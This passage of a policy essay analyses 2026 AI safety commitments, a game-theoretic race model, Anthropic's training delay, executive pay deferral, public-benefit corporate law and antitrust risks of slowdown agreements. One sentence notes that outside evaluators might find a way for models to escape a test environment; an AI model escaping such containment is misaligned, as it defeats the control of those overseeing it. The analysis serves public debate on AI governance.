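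The accord applies the same terms to every signatory, as a common rule would, but nobody can enforce it. A company that pays for a thorough audit can't easily tell whether its rivals have bought a cheap one, because all the results can stay private. The accord therefore does little to build the trust that Askell and colleagues consider important.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer can still choose its own pace and gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could reduce risk by making developers do more safety work. Gan tests this by raising each developer's safety spending from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent, but the developers also raise the share they spend on research from 50 to 75 per cent, the most the model then allows. With the same safety spending, a rule on pace for all developers would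 cut the risk to 4 per cent.

Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If this research were a quarter more productive and the developers kept the same pace, the risk would be 63 per cent. But the developers would respond by speeding up, which would raise the risk to 66 per cent. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding but would not prevent this response.

Gan's model doesn't measure how well the audits themselves would work. An outside evaluator that found a way for models to escape a test environment could prevent a serious accident even if nobody slowed down.

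Washington has relied on voluntary promises before. In 2023 seven companies, and later eight more, made safety commitments that the White House called "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The earlier promises were broader in one respect. O'Brien and Miller reported that companies were to disclose their technology's flaws and risks publicly, including effects on fairness and bias. They also quoted James Steyer of Common Sense Media, who said that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge".

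### Anthropic's decision to slow down

Anthropic, which in February had dropped its original promise to pause, went further than the accord two months after signing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. The company has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work that makes later models more powerful.

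The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. A small effect is unsurprising because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its announcement doesn't bind other developers.

The 14-day wait is probably a small burden too. Suppose a new model would let Anthropic's researchers work 20 per cent faster than the previous one. They could then do 14 days of old-model work in about 11.7 days, so each wait would set them back by about 2.3 days. The wait gives staff two weeks to look for dangerous behaviour before the model starts helping to build its successor. That seems worth the delay for risks that testing can find quickly.

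These steps can help even if they barely delay a powerful model. Better security, for example, could stop someone from stealing it. The steps also give other companies an example to copy. But Anthropic can reverse them at any time, as it did with its promise to pause.

### Deferred pay and public-benefit companies

A company can make its promises harder to abandon by changing whom it pays and when. Suppose an executive will receive a $10 million bonus for launching a product that has a 10 per cent chance of causing serious harm. The company holds back half the bonus for five years, and will cancel that half if the harm appears within that time and the board accepts that the product caused it. If the harm is direct, there might be an 80 per cent chance that it appears in time and a 90 per cent chance that the board accepts that the product caused it, so the executive's expected loss is $360,000.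 If the harm is indirect, those chances might be 20 and 10 per cent, and the expected loss is only $10,000.

Holding an executive's bonus for longer would help when harm appears late, but not when the harm is hard to trace. It could also discourage the executive from commissioning studies, because evidence of harm might cost them the bonus. A company that wanted executives to look for indirect harm could instead make part of the bonus depend on completing an independent study, whatever it found.

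Some companies have adopted a legal form that allows them to consider more than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's commercial arm became one in 2025. Under Delaware law, directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Those people might well include a newspaper reader harmed by a social media feed.

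However, the reader could not enforce this duty. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the company can sue. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need only $2 million of its shares, if that is less. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, 2 per cent would be worth $40 billion, so a listing would make it far easier for shareholders to sue, but few would have a financial reason to do so on behalf of newspaper readers.

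The legal form gives directors more freedom to accept lower profits for the public's benefit. This helps directors who already want to delay a product, but it gives other directors little reason to find out whether they should delay one.

### Collusion, entrenchment and foreign rivals

Agreements to slow down can harm customers by making them wait longer for better products. On 18 September 2026, 11 days before the companies signed the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

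This worry has a precedent involving harm to outsiders. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big car makers of conspiring since 1953 to avoid competing over equipment to control exhaust pollution. If one company had developed a cleaner car, regulators might have required the others to match it, so all of them could gain by moving slowly. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation on research, and they settled the case that year without admitting wrongdoing.

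Gan distinguishes agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't argue that an exemption would be harmless. Justice Department guidance already lets officials weigh the benefits of some research ventures and standards against the harm to competition. The common rule in Gan's model maximises the developers' joint value, not the public's, so a competition authority would have good reason to examine it. A rule that a government sets after hearing from customers and critics is safer than one that rivals agree on in private.

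Common rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would be about 0.025 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million. Exempting small companies reduces this problem, but a small company can still do a lot of harm.

In Gan's model of a race between developers, the risk is 53 per cent with two developers, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. The lower risk with fewer developers is a weak argument for protecting incumbents, because the model leaves out prices, customers and the possibility that two dominant companies would find it easier to agree not to look for a harm they both cause.

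Foreign rivals are a more serious problem for limits on research than for rules on what companies sell. A country that slows its own developers may be in much the same position as a single restrained company in Gan's model, unless it has a long lead or other countries agree to the same limit. Rules on sales, however, can cover foreign companies too. The EU's platform law applies to Meta and X, although both are American, because they have European users. A country could similarly require every company to run a regional trial before launching a feed there, wherever the company built it.

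### Slower releases and the search for indirect harm

None of the promises made in 2026 includes money to look for indirect harm. The accord lists only direct dangers, and Anthropic's delay is for security and alignment. A company could keep all of these promises without asking how its products affect newspapers or wages.

Extra time before release may not help much. It can even postpone the discovery of indirect harm, since the reactions that cause the harm start only after release. A gradual release, such as a regional trial, is more useful.

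Cooperation could make research cheaper for each company. The firm in the earlier example refused a $5 million study that would have saved it only $3.9 million. If five companies sold similar products and each expected to save that much, they could split the cost and pay $1 million each. No company would then have to pay alone for research that helps its rivals. Sharing the cost would not help if all the companies feared the results, and a joint study that they controlled could become an agreement not to find anything. The Justice Department suspected the car makers of such an agreement.

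A rule for all companies could avoid this by requiring each one to release its feed in some regions first and give the data to researchers it hadn't chosen. No company would lose customers to a rival that skipped the trial, and the companies could not agree among themselves to leave newspapers out of the trial.
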